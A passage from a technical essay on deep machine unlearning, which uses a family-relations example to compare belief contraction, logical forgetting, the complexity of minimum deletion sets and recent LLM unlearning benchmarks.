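These conditions make the choices consistent with one another but don't determine the ranking. Gärdenfors based it on a belief's value for inquiry and deliberation, which is why laws of nature generally rank above single observations. That might justify keeping R2 and deleting a fact about one family, but it helps much less in choosing between the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of how to build working systems for belief change, notes that AGM needs a preference structure but gives limited guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. The survey adds that the operations are computationally intractable in the worst case.

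The beliefs in a forget request don't belong to a person with their own inquiries, so it isn't clear whose values the ranking should express. Camila might prefer the model to lose her husband's name. Xavier might prefer it to lose his son's name, or he might care more about keeping that name. A company could count how often users ask about each fact and delete the less popular one. This is easy to measure, but it consistently disadvantages people whom few users ask about. The request "forget that Camila's child is Wyatt" doesn't specify a preference between h and f.

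The choice also affects how much must be deleted for later requests. Suppose the operator deletes h to satisfy Camila, and next month Xavier asks the model to forget f. Both facts are then gone. If the operator had deleted f instead, Xavier's request would have required no further deletion and the model would still have h. A ranking made for one request can't take this into account unless the operator can predict later ones.

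### Weakening a fact or forgetting a word

Deleting whole facts also loses harmless information. The fact h, that Camila's husband is Xavier, implies that Camila is married, which alone doesn't help anyone reach Wyatt. Contraction could keep "Camila is married" in a closed belief set, which contains it as a separate sentence, but deleting h from a list of facts loses both.

In 2018, Franz Baader and colleagues proposed "gentle repair" for description logics, the formal languages behind many medical and technical vocabularies. It replaces a sentence from each support with a weaker one that follows from it, instead of deleting the sentence as the classical method does. If h is replaced with "Camila is married", f can stay. A weakened sentence may still combine with others to imply the target, so the operator has to check again and perhaps weaken further.

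Weakening keeps more information, but it also adds choices, because the operator must decide whether to weaken h or f and by how much. "Camila's husband is a dentist" is weaker than h, but it still identifies him if the village has only one dentist.

In some cases no best repair exists. Baader and colleagues proved this with an example that can be restated in terms of a clan. Suppose that, under the rules, every member of the clan has a recorded parent in the clan, and anyone with a recorded parent in the clan is a member. The target is the statement that Wyatt is a member. It implies that he has a recorded parent, that this parent has a recorded parent, and so on without end. The operator can safely keep any of these weaker statements, because none of them is about membership. But any finite list of them stops at some generation, and a list that goes one generation further keeps more.

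### A unique answer to a different question

Fangzhen Lin and Ray Reiter proposed another approach in 1994, which removes part of the language a system uses to express its beliefs. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, explain the difference using the nursery rhyme about the death of Cock Robin. Someone who can no longer support the belief that the cook killed him has one belief to withdraw, while someone whose language has no concept of killing has to work out what they can still say.

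For simple sentences, the method for forgetting p goes back to George Boole in 1854. It takes everything the system holds, once with p replaced by "true" and once with p replaced by "false", and joins the two versions with "or". Forgetting q from "if p then q, and if q then r" leaves "if p then r". The method gives only one result. It also removes sentences that contraction would keep. In the example where the system holds only "Camila's child is Wyatt or Bruno", forgetting t leaves only a logical truth.

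Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, generalizes the idea to any logic with a well-defined notion of consequence. Forgetting a symbol means keeping every consequence of the original beliefs that can be stated without it. He argues that forgetting operates on a language while contraction operates on beliefs, but notes that the field has no generally agreed definition of forgetting.

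The single result doesn't help Camila, however. Lin and Reiter distinguished between forgetting a fact and forgetting a relation. To forget the fact t, Boole's recipe considers one version in which t is true and one in which it is false. The false version contradicts m and R1, so only the true version remains. All seven other facts survive, and so do the rules, except that they no longer apply to Camila and Wyatt as parent and child. Formally, t no longer follows, but anyone who reads that Wyatt's mother is Camila can still infer it. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, which holds the rules fixed, this is superficial unlearning.

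Forgetting the relation "child" does worse in one respect, because it also removes the fact that Nora is Camila's child, and it still leaves m. Forgetting the name "Wyatt" comes closer to the request, because it removes every sentence that mentions him, including m, f, s and i. But Delgrande's definition keeps whatever the remaining words can express. If the language includes "there is someone who", the system still holds that Camila has a child whose father is Xavier, whose sister is Nora and who is the father of Ivo. Anyone who knows who Ivo's father is can tell that this child is Wyatt.

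## How hard is it to compute the smallest set to delete?

An operator with many acceptable deletion sets will often want one that removes the fewest facts, called a minimum deletion set. A minimal deletion set only has to contain no smaller deletion set. Finding one minimal set is easy, but finding a minimum set can be very hard, and there can be too many minimal sets to list.

To find a minimal set, the operator can start with a deletion set that is too large, such as the whole knowledge base, and go through it once, restoring each fact unless that would make the target derivable. Wu and colleagues prune their deletion sets in much this way. Each step computes the closure once, so a knowledge base of 700 facts needs at most 700 closure computations. With fixed rules like the family's, each computation takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the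 number of facts. Computer scientists usually regard this as manageable.

The order in which the operator puts facts back affects how many stay deleted. Suppose the family's knowledge base also contains the fact that Nora's brother is Wyatt, and a sixth rule says that if X has child C and C's brother is Y, then Y is X's child. Now n (Camila's child is Nora) implies t together with either s or the new fact. If the operator puts n back before the other two, both of those must stay out, and the minimal set has six facts. In any other order, n stays out and the set has five. If n implied t together with any one of ten such facts, putting n back first would leave all ten deleted, when deleting n instead would have been enough.

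Listing all the minimal deletion sets can be harder than finding a smallest one. Suppose a target has ten supports of two facts each, with no fact in common. Apart from the target itself, a minimal deletion set contains one fact from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these sets. With twenty pairs, there are more than a million. All of these sets have the same size, so finding a minimum set is trivial.

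### A reduction from vertex cover

The problem becomes hard when supports overlap, because deleting one fact then changes which others need to go. Finding a minimum deletion set is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm that works in every case would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No such algorithm is known, and most computer scientists think none exists. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into a case of the new problem with the same answer.

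The usual starting point is the vertex cover problem. In a network of points connected by lines, a vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. Deciding whether a network has a cover of at most k points is NP-hard.

Thapa and Staab (2026), in *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog*, translate this into a deletion problem with a single rule (Datalog is the standard language for rules of the kind used here):

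edge(x, y) ∧ P(x) ∧ P(y) → Goal

The knowledge base has a fact edge(x, y) for every line in the network and a fact P(x) for every point. The operator can delete the P facts but not the edge facts. For example, suppose the points are researchers, and edge(x, y) means that x and y have published a paper together, which is public knowledge. P(x) means that x attended a certain private meeting, and Goal is the statement that two co-authors both attended.

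Suppose C is a vertex cover and the operator deletes P(x) for every x in C. Every line has at least one end in C, so no two co-authors both keep their attendance facts, and the rule can't yield Goal. Conversely, suppose the operator deletes some set of attendance facts that blocks Goal. Every line must then have at least one end whose fact is gone, because otherwise the rule would apply to that pair and yield Goal. So the researchers whose attendance the operator deleted form a vertex cover. The two sets always have the same number of members, so a smallest deletion set gives a smallest vertex cover.

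For instance, if five researchers form a ring in which each has published with the next, Goal has five supports. Deleting one person's attendance breaks only two of them, so the operator must delete three people's attendance.

The rule stays the same for every network, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of facts and the way they overlap. The ban on deleting edge facts keeps the proof short but isn't essential, because deleting P(x) breaks the one support that deleting edge(x, y) would break, and perhaps others.

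Wu and colleagues measure how deeply a method has unlearned a fact by its recall, which is the share of a minimal deletion set that the method removed. If there are several minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest share. They say that calculating recall "can be NP-hard", and they cite an algorithms textbook instead of giving a proof. Finding the set with the highest share is a different task from finding the smallest set.

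The claim is correct, though, and a small addition to the vertex cover construction proves it. Let the knowledge base also store Goal as a fact, and suppose an unlearning method removed only that. Every minimal deletion set contains Goal, so the method has removed exactly one fact from each. Its recall is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest set, and anyone who could always calculate recall exactly could work out the size of the smallest vertex cover. (In the original family example, a method that removes only t has a recall of one fifth.)

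Wu and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by generating minimal deletion sets at random and using the best match among them. For more than half of the facts in their data, this method produced between 6 and 17 different sets. The sample may miss the best match, so the approximation can understate recall but never overstate it.

The proof uses a rule chosen for convenience, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for Wu and colleagues' 48 family rules. Proving that would require translating vertex cover, or another hard problem, into family relationships.

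### Fewest deletions or fewest losses

Database researchers call the same problem deletion propagation. A user wants a row to disappear from a view, and the system must work out which stored facts to delete. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) distinguishes between the goals of deleting as few stored facts as possible and losing as few other rows of the view as possible.

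One of their examples has a table of users and their groups, and another of groups and the files they can open. The view lists which user can open which file. Suppose Ada can open the payroll file through several groups. To revoke this access, the administrator must remove either Ada or the file from each of these groups. Deleting the fewest stored facts is easy, since one deletion per group is necessary and sufficient.

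Protecting all other access is much harder. For Bob to keep access to the payroll file, at least one of his groups must keep it, so the administrator must remove Ada from that group instead. For Ada to keep access to the holiday calendar, she must stay in at least one group that has it, so the administrator must remove the payroll file from that group. With many users and files, these requirements interact. Buneman and colleagues proved that deciding whether the administrator can satisfy them all is NP-hard, by translating a logic puzzle into this problem, with each group representing a variable that can be true or false.

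Queries can be classified by the operations they use. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, projection drops columns, join combines rows from different tables that share a value, and union merges results.

| Operations in the query | Finding the fewest stored facts to delete | Deciding whether a deletion without other losses exists |
|---|---|---|
| Projection and join | NP-hard | NP-hard |
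| Join and union | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Selection, projection and union | Polynomial time | Polynomial time (one always exists) |
| Selection and join | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

The family rules need all the operations in the first two rows. R2 joins h and f on Xavier and drops Xavier from the conclusion, and several rules with the same conclusion amount to a union. But an NP-hard class can contain easy queries, as Ada's case shows. In the proof that finding the fewest stored facts to delete is hard for projection and join, the query also gets longer as the problem grows, whereas an operator normally has a fixed set of rules and a growing number of facts.

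In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) define the resilience of a query as the smallest number of facts whose deletion makes the query false. They prove that for a fixed query consisting of a single rule that uses no relation twice and whose premises are all stored facts, computing resilience either takes polynomial time or is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard but with solutions that are quick to check.

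The hard rules are those that contain a triad, a set of three deletable premises in which any two are linked through shared variables that don't appear in the third. One example is the rule that there is a conflict of interest if x manages y, y has lent money to z, and z is married to x. The management and loan premises share y, the loan and marriage premises share z, and the marriage and management premises share x. In each case the shared variable doesn't appear in the remaining premise, so the three premises form a triad and finding the fewest facts to delete is NP-complete.

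Adding a premise can make the problem easier. Suppose the rule also requires that x be a director. Deleting "x is a director" breaks at least as many supports as deleting "x manages y" or the marriage, so the operator only needs to consider deleting directorships and loans. A triad needs three premises, so these two can't form one.

These results carry over only partly to recursive rules, whose conclusions can serve as premises again. R3 is recursive because it derives one child of Camila's from another. Thapa and Staab prove that a smallest deletion set is still a smallest set with at least one fact from every support. Finding one is also still hard in recursive rule languages, since they allow ordinary rules such as the one for vertex cover. The triad test does not carry over, and it fails even for the vertex cover rule, which uses P twice and is hard although it has only two deletable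 premises.

Recursion also affects the size and number of supports. If the rules are fixed and non-recursive, the operator can rewrite each one in terms of stored facts, and no support then has more facts than the longest rewritten rule has premises. The number of supports is therefore polynomial in the number of facts. With recursive rules, a support can grow with the knowledge base, and there can be exponentially many supports.

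### When a cut solves the problem

Recursive rules can still give an easy problem. Suppose two rules say that x works under y if x reports to y or to someone who works under y. The target is that Ada works under Ben. Every support is a chain of reporting lines from Ada to Ben, so the operator has to delete enough lines to break every chain. Finding the smallest set of lines that does this is the minimum cut problem, which algorithms solve in polynomial time. The size of that set equals the largest number of chains that share no line.

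Thapa and Staab use such a network to show that the number of supports can matter very little. One version has ten levels of management between Ada and Ben, with two people at each. Ada reports to both people on the lowest level, each of them reports to both people on the next, and so on up to Ben. This gives 40 reporting facts and 1,024 chains of eleven facts each. There is no need to list the chains, because deleting the two facts that say whom Ada reports to breaks all of them.

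We can also treat the family example as a network if we ignore the direction of the facts. Five paths connect Camila and Wyatt: t alone, m alone, h and f through Xavier, n and s through Nora, and g and i through Ivo. No two paths share a fact, so a cut needs at least five facts, and one from each path is enough. This matches the five that the operator deleted earlier.

An unlearning method called DUMIC uses a cut to choose deletions. This approach is attractive, but a path through a network of facts isn't necessarily a support. When the operator merges several supports into one network, their paths can cross at a shared point and create connections that don't match any rule.

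Suppose Camila is a director, the stock keeper and the van driver of a small company, which has its head office, boardroom and warehouse in Porto. The target is that she works in Porto. The rules say that directors work at the head office and in the boardroom, and that stock keepers and drivers work at the warehouse. There are four supports:

- director and head office
- director and boardroom
- stock keeper and warehouse
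- driver and warehouse

Deleting "director" and "warehouse", along with the target itself, is enough. But in the merged network, three links lead from Camila to the company and three from the company to Porto, giving nine paths. One of them runs from "driver" to "head office", although no rule places drivers there. The smallest cut has three links, so the operator's deletion is safe but removes one fact more than necessary.

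The fix here is to split the company into two points. "Director" leads to the first, which has links to Porto for the head office and the boardroom. The other jobs lead to the second, whose only link to Porto is the warehouse. The smallest cut then has two links, which is correct.

In *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024), Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues work out when this kind of remedy is possible for rules that recognize paths by their sequence of relations. If the relation at each step is enough to determine which relations may follow, they can build a network whose smallest cut is the smallest deletion set. For a fixed pattern, this takes time almost proportional to the number of facts.

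Other patterns are NP-hard, even one as simple as a path of two links with the same relation, such as "parent of" twice. It is therefore NP-hard to find the fewest parent facts to delete so that the knowledge base no longer implies that anyone is a grandparent. Amarilli and colleagues consider queries that leave the ends of the path open, whereas a forget request names a subject and an object, which can make the problem easier. To hide only that Camila is Ivo's grandparent, the operator deletes one fact for each person who links them.

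### Nearly smallest sets

If the supports are short and the operator has a list of them, a simple method gets reasonably close to the minimum. The operator picks any support that is still complete, deletes all its facts, and repeats until no complete support is left. The chosen supports have no facts in common, and any deletion set must contain at least one fact from each. So if no support has more than d facts, the method deletes at most d times as many facts as necessary.

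For the ring of five researchers, it deletes four attendance facts, one for each member of two pairs, although deleting three would be enough. Pruning then restores one of the four.

Another method repeatedly deletes the fact that appears in the most unbroken supports. With 1,000 supports, this deletes at most about seven and a half times the minimum number of facts, and usually far fewer. Buneman and colleagues showed that, for queries with projection and join, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better ratio as problems grow, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Their proof uses very long supports, so this limit doesn't contradict the guarantee for short ones.

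An operator with a few hundred facts may not need to approximate. Amarilli and colleagues report that Neha Makhija and Wolfgang Gatterbauer have written the resilience problem as an integer linear program, a standard form of problem that general-purpose software can often solve exactly at modest sizes.

### Richer logics

All these methods need a program that can determine whether the remaining facts imply the target. The rules so far make this possible because they never introduce new names. A finite knowledge base therefore has only finitely many possible conclusions, and computing its closure always stops.

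First-order logic, which has "every", "some" and "not", gives no such guarantee. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of premises and every sentence, whether the sentence follows. A program can search for a proof and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end. A deletion set works only if no proof of the target remains, so an operator may never get confirmation that a good set works. Pruning can get stuck at a single fact for the same reason.

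Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, found another kind of limit, which applies even when a program can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. They study AGM contraction operators, each of which must handle every sentence someone might want to give up. They call a belief set non-finitary if it contains infinitely many sentences that differ in meaning. For example, in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens over an endless series of days, the belief that Mauricio swims every day implies that he swims today, that he swims tomorrow, and so on.

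Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that every non-finitary belief set has some contraction operator that satisfies all the AGM postulates but that no program can compute. The theorem covers logics they call compendious, which have "and", "or" and "not", infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, and a different belief set for every set of possible worlds. Linear temporal logic and monadic second-order logic are both compendious. The theorem also assumes that the system's notation for belief sets can express at least one rational result for every contraction. In their introduction, they claim uncomputability "in all non-finitary logics", which is broader than what they prove.

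The proof works by counting. Klumpp and Ribeiro show that every non-finitary belief set contains an infinite list of sentences, any two of which form a logical truth when joined by "or". In their example, sentence number n says that if Mauricio swims n days from now, he swims on at least two days overall. No two of these sentences can both be false, because he would then have swum on two different days but on fewer than two days overall. Each way of ordering the list gives a different rational operator. There are more orderings than programs, so no program can compute some of these operators.

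The theorem still allows computable operators. For linear temporal logic, Klumpp and Ribeiro construct a large class of them that satisfy all the postulates. The construction represents beliefs with Büchi automata, which are simple machines that read infinite sequences.

The theorem doesn't cover Camila's request, because a finite table about a fixed set of people allows only finitely many sentences with different meanings. Even in temporal logic, the uncomputable operators are a problem only for a system that must answer every possible request. If the result of a single request has a finite description, some program can always print that description.

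## Who decides which inferences count?

Camila's request specifies one fact but no inference rules. The operator has been using five rules, two of which have exceptions. R2 derives t (Camila's child is Wyatt) from h (her husband is Xavier) and f (Wyatt's father is Xavier), which is wrong if Wyatt is Xavier's son by an earlier marriage and Camila is his stepmother. R3 derives t from n (Camila's child is Nora) and s (Wyatt's sister is Nora), which is wrong if Nora and Wyatt share only a father.

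If the operator drops both rules, the supports for t are {t}, {m} and {g, i}, where m is the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, and g and i are the facts identifying Ivo's grandmother and father. The operator then has to delete t, m and either g or i. With all five rules, there were eight smallest deletion sets of five facts each, while the remaining three rules give two sets of three facts each. The facts about Camila's husband, Wyatt's father and Wyatt's sister can stay.

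The choice of rules also affects how well an unlearning method scores. Besides recall, Wu and colleagues measure accuracy, which is the share of the facts outside the minimal deletion set that the method left alone. Suppose one method removes t, m, f, s and g, and a more cautious one removes only t, m and g:

| Facts removed | Recall and accuracy with R1 to R5 | Recall and accuracy without R2 and R3 |
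|---|---|---|
| t, m, f, s, g | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.6 |
| t, m, g | 0.6 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If all five rules count, the first method is perfect and the cautious one leaves two routes to Wyatt open. If R2 and R3 don't count, the cautious method is perfect and the first has removed two harmless facts.

### The published family rules

Wu and colleagues call their 48 rules realistic, and their 2024 paper prints the ten that conclude that one person is another's child. Only two of the ten always hold: if A is B's mother, then B is A's child, and the same is true if A is B's father. Six others infer that one sibling's parent is also the other's, as R3 does, so they fail for half-siblings.

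The last two rules are stranger because, as printed, they make the spouse of Camila's child Camila's child too. If Nora marries Paul, the rules make Paul Camila's child, and a sibling rule then does the same for Paul's sister Rosa. If Wyatt marries Rosa, t follows from n, the two marriages and the fact that Paul is Rosa's brother. An operator who had kept n would have to delete one of the other three facts, although none of them is about Wyatt's parents. The two rules may be misprints for the rules that a wife's child is also her husband's and that a husband's child is also his wife's. R2, the paper's opening example, isn't among the ten, but its conclusion could still follow in two steps if one of the other 38 rules makes a father's wife the mother.

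The sibling rules probably do no harm in the invented network. The program that generated it gives each person parents, a spouse and children, and draws the number of children for each couple, so half-siblings seem not to occur. The same rules would be less reliable for real families, where remarriage is common. Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning "with respect to the rule set" and leave more sophisticated deduction to later work.

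### Inferences that a rule list leaves out

Dropping R2 because of stepmothers isn't satisfactory either. Most people who learned that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father would guess that she is Wyatt's mother, and such guesses are usually right. Logicians call this kind of rule a default, meaning that it applies unless there is a sign of an exception.

Removing a fact never makes a new conclusion possible when rules have no exceptions, but it can when rules are defaults. Suppose the operator treats R2 as a default, and the system stores the fact that Xavier was a widower when he married Camila. That fact blocks the inference, because Wyatt may be the first wife's son. If Xavier then asks the system to forget his first marriage and the operator complies, nothing blocks R2, and h and f lead to t again, so honouring Xavier's request undoes Camila's. The procedures for finding small deletion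 sets all assume that deleting more facts can't allow new inferences, so with defaults the operator would have to recheck every earlier request after each new one.

Elimination is missing from the family rules for a different reason, which is that rules of this form cannot handle an "or". If the system holds that Wyatt's mother is one of the village's two doctors, Camila and Dana, and that Dana has no children, a reader will infer that Camila is his mother, but none of the rules can derive this.

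Other inferences depend on a list being complete. Suppose four women gave birth to four babies at a village clinic in one week, and the system can match every mother and baby except Camila and Wyatt. It can infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother, but only with the further premise that the clinic's records left no one out. Refusals can leak the same information. If a model names the mother of every baby except Wyatt and the baby of every woman except Camila, a user can infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother.

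Sometimes a conclusion is only the best explanation of what someone knows. Suppose Camila signed Wyatt's school reports, paid for his dentist and spent every Christmas with him. An aunt or a guardian might have done all of this, but she is more likely his mother. A rule that inferred parenthood from any one of these facts would be absurd, and a rule for this exact combination would be useless for anyone else.

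### When almost everything is evidence

Once the operator accepts inferences that are only probable, it is hard to say which ones to exclude. Under the usual definition, a fact e is evidence for t if it raises the probability of t, that is, if P(t | e) > P(t), so even a very small increase counts.

Wu and colleagues' data illustrate this. None of their 48 rules uses the 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, so a perfect method would leave all of those facts in place. But the program that invented the people usually gave a child the same birthplace as a parent. It also based each child's birth year on the mother's and gave children their father's surname. These patterns are realistic, and they help someone who wants to know who is related to whom.

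Birthplace and birth year can help reveal who Wyatt's mother is, even though a reviewer would not regard either as a family secret. Suppose Camila is one of 40 women in the network who are equally likely to be his mother, so the odds that she is are 1 to 39, a probability of 2.5 per cent. She and Wyatt were born in the same state. If this is true of 80 per cent of mothers and children but only 10 per cent of unrelated pairs, the odds rise eightfold to 8 to 39, or about 17 per cent. If the gap between their birth years is also three times as common between mother and child as between other pairs, the odds rise to 24 to 39, or 38 per cent.

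The operator could set a threshold and count only evidence that raises the probability of t above, say, 90 per cent. But the threshold would have to apply to combinations of facts, because clues that are weak separately can be strong together. A knowledge base of 700 facts has about 245,000 pairs and 57 million groups of three. Some evidence also can't be removed while the model still discusses the people concerned. In the invented network, for example, Wyatt's surname is a clue to who his father is.

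A stricter threshold means more deletion, and the strictest would remove nearly all the model's information about Camila and Wyatt. Using only deductive rules avoids this, but it excludes every inference that is less than certain, including R2, which most people would accept. Any workable scope must fall between these extremes, and researchers have chosen different scopes.

### Four kinds of question

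Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, define the scope by the questions that an unlearned model should no longer answer. In an earlier version, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) use the fact that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. Besides the original question, the scope includes:

- the same question in other words
- the question with another name for the subject, such as Charles Philip Arthur George
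- the reverse question, which asks who William's father is
- a question one step further on, such as when Prince Charles's son has his birthday

Questions about the author of *Jane Eyre* or the first emperor of Rome are outside the scope. (The example treats the answer as unique, but Charles has two sons, so a model that answered "Harry" would be correct and would have revealed nothing about William.)

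The 2025 version tests 13 unlearning methods on two models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Its questions come from collections about invented authors and the Harry Potter books, and from ZsRE, a set of factual questions that researchers normally use for knowledge editing. ZsRE supplies 293 questions with a substituted subject, 385 reverse questions and 1,037 one-step questions, a quarter of them to forget and the rest to retain. The 2026 version covers 15 methods and finds that unlearned models can still recall paraphrased answers and still hold the target facts in their intermediate layers.

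The paper argues that labelling every related piece of knowledge is too laborious and proposes PERMU, a method that is meant to generalize without such labels. PERMU adds noise to the most sensitive words in a question, compares the resulting answer probabilities with the original ones, and trains the model to lower the probabilities that fell when the noise was added. The reported gains over other methods are at most 50.40 per cent on the target data and 40.73 per cent on the related questions.

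In the family, this scope covers t, m and the conclusions that follow from t, but not the pairs of facts that imply t. A model could forget t and m, keep the facts about Camila's husband, Wyatt's father, Nora and Ivo, and still pass the rephrased, renamed and reverse questions. Wu and colleagues would call this superficial unlearning, because the model could still infer t in three ways.

### An ideal set that points the wrong way

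A second proposal describes the scope as a set of texts. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, start from the real forget set, which contains the passages in the training data that match the request. They then define an ideal forget set, which adds every text outside the training data that is equivalent to one of those passages:

D_ideal = D_real ∪ {x′ ∉ D : x′ ~ x for some x in D_real}

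Here D is the training data, and x′ ~ x means that the two texts are semantically equivalent. The paper's examples of equivalents are "paraphrases or logical entailments".

Paraphrases and entailments are quite different, though. The sample request is to forget that Ron is 16 years old, which entails that Ron is a teenager, that Ron is under 40, and that somebody is 16. If the ideal set includes all entailments, a model must forget many harmless things, whereas a set limited to true equivalents is sensible but small. Either way, the set omits the most dangerous facts, which are those that entail Ron's age, such as his date of birth together with today's date. The definition covers only what his age entails.

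The set they actually build for single facts is narrower still. The target model rewrites the sentence in different styles and structures until new versions no longer add variety, often after one round. This set can catch a model that has only learned to avoid one wording, which earlier tests could miss, but it doesn't test reasoning of any kind.

### Six forms of reasoning

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, go furthest in listing kinds of inference. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has questions of six logical forms:

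- Chain: follow one fact to another, for example from a man's country of citizenship to its continent
- Rule and case: apply a general rule, such as what all Seekers in the Harry Potter books must do, to one Seeker
- Alias: carry a property over from one name to another name for the same thing
- Shared property: find what two things have in common
- Elimination: rule out one alternative and name the other
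- Backward: conclude from a missing consequence that the condition didn't hold

Four of these forms come from a list of nine in an earlier logic benchmark. Qian and colleagues left out the other five because three combine simpler forms and two only rearrange a statement. They had GPT-4o write 500 questions of each form from a Wikidata-based collection, and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books. The questions do not name the forgotten fact or the intermediate step, and another model checked that each question broke down into the intended steps.

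The study tested six methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, and NPO is a gentler variant that treats the text as a rejected answer. Task vector subtracts the change in weights that extra training on the text would cause. PALU flattens the probabilities of the model's most likely next words, RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the text, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to key words.

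The score, forget quality, is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it. A score of 100 per cent means that the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means that it answers more of them than before. These are some of the results for a model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B:

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
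|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 84.0 |
| NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| Task vector | 60.9 | 70.5 | 25.8 | 40.6 |
| PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | -0.9 |
| RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
| Attention shifting | 56.5 | 39.8 | 78.5 | 65.1 |

PALU is the best method on direct questions and the worst on backward ones, while gradient ascent is fourth on direct questions and first on backward ones. A tester who used only direct questions and chains, as most earlier benchmarks do, would choose between PALU and task vector without learning that PALU had no effect on backward questions.

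Still, the backward results may not measure knowledge. One published example states that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, adds that X will not, and asks what follows. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could answer that X isn't his student, and unlearning shouldn't change that. High scores may also reflect damage to a model's general reasoning, which would lower its accuracy on every multi-step question. On a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, PALU left only about half of the original score on a general reasoning test. Qian and colleagues also report a forget quality of 93.0 per cent for PALU on that model, which is hard to reconcile with 21.0 on direct questions and -26.0 on rule-and-case questions in their main results.

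The chain questions raise the older dispute over whether a model must also forget the conclusions that follow from a forgotten fact. In one, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the model has to name the continent where he held citizenship. The benchmark counts "Europe" as a failure to forget. Under the definition of deep unlearning, that answer is harmless because it doesn't imply France.

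Qian and colleagues also tried to restore forgotten answers without supplying any new information, by sampling several answers, repeating key words in the question, or rounding the model's weights to four bits. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, rounding restored 85.7 per cent of the forgotten direct answers and 88.5 per cent of the multi-step ones. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, so deciding which inferences to forget was hardly the main problem in these cases.

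Wei and colleagues extract a graph of related facts from the model, with a confidence for each, and use powerful language models to judge whether the target can still be inferred from it. The judges can use defaults and likely explanations, which a fixed list would exclude. But the standard then depends on what the judge happens to infer. A stronger judge may later find a route to the target that an earlier one missed, and the same unlearned model would then fail.

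### What has to stay

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that forgetting and retaining are different kinds of problem. The facts to forget are finite, but forgetting must hold however someone asks about them, including indirectly. The facts to retain are everything else the model knows, which nobody can list, so a test can only sample them. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retained facts in effect define what a model must forget, so a benchmark that doesn't closely mark the boundary between the two can't distinguish forgetting from suppression, or retention from collateral damage.

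The SUITE benchmark covers four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, with 25 facts to forget in each. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and an indirect question refers only to the disaster of January 1986. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in answer to any of them.

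The retained questions cover 16 distances from the topic. The nearest are about the shuttle Challenger but not the disaster, such as the year of its first flight, and the farthest are about other accidents and space missions. Some have the same form as a forget question ("How many seconds...") but are about Usain Bolt. Others share only a word with the topic, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

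To see how much the scope of a test matters, Peleg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a simpler set, modelled on an earlier benchmark, that had only direct questions about the facts to forget. They then counted the facts that the model still revealed:

| Method | Direct questions only | Direct and indirect | Reverse | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
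| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 92% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

PDU balances forgetting against retention as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse. RMU cuts the number of facts the model reveals from 23 to one on the narrowest test but removes none on the widest. For NPO and PDU, nearly all of the difference between the two tests comes from the reverse questions. Some of these questions may be too harsh, because a model that has forgotten the 73-second figure could still guess "Challenger" when asked which shuttle broke apart after liftoff.

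Retention scores also depend on which questions are tested. On the retained questions used in training, the model unlearned with NPO scored 76.5 per cent, far above the original model's 27.7. On new questions at the same distances from the topic, it scored 20.8, against 36.0 for the original. On the nearest questions, about the shuttle itself, the original model answered 44 per cent correctly and the unlearned models between 0 and 16 per cent. When Peleg and colleagues trained on SUITE's own questions, which mark the boundary in more detail, every method except RMU produced much more reliable forgetting, and JensUn++ kept almost all of its general retention score.

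The argument that nobody can list the retained facts is convincing, but it leaves the boundary to the people who write the questions. Peleg and colleagues say that every fact disjoint from the target must stay. The fact h, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and the fact f both differ from t, so both should stay. But together they imply t by R2, and Peleg and colleagues also want no inference from retained facts to reveal the target. Whether h and f are disjoint from t therefore depends on whether R2 counts, and the retained set doesn't determine that.

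### The case for a short list

A tester can reply that a test needs a stated list of rules, but the list doesn't need to be complete. Anyone who knows the list can repeat the test, compare two methods under the same rules, and object to a particular rule.

The reply has a sound logical basis. If the rules have no exceptions and the list R is part of a longer list R′, then everything that follows by R also follows by R′:

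Ω(K \ U, R) ⊆ Ω(K \ U, R′)

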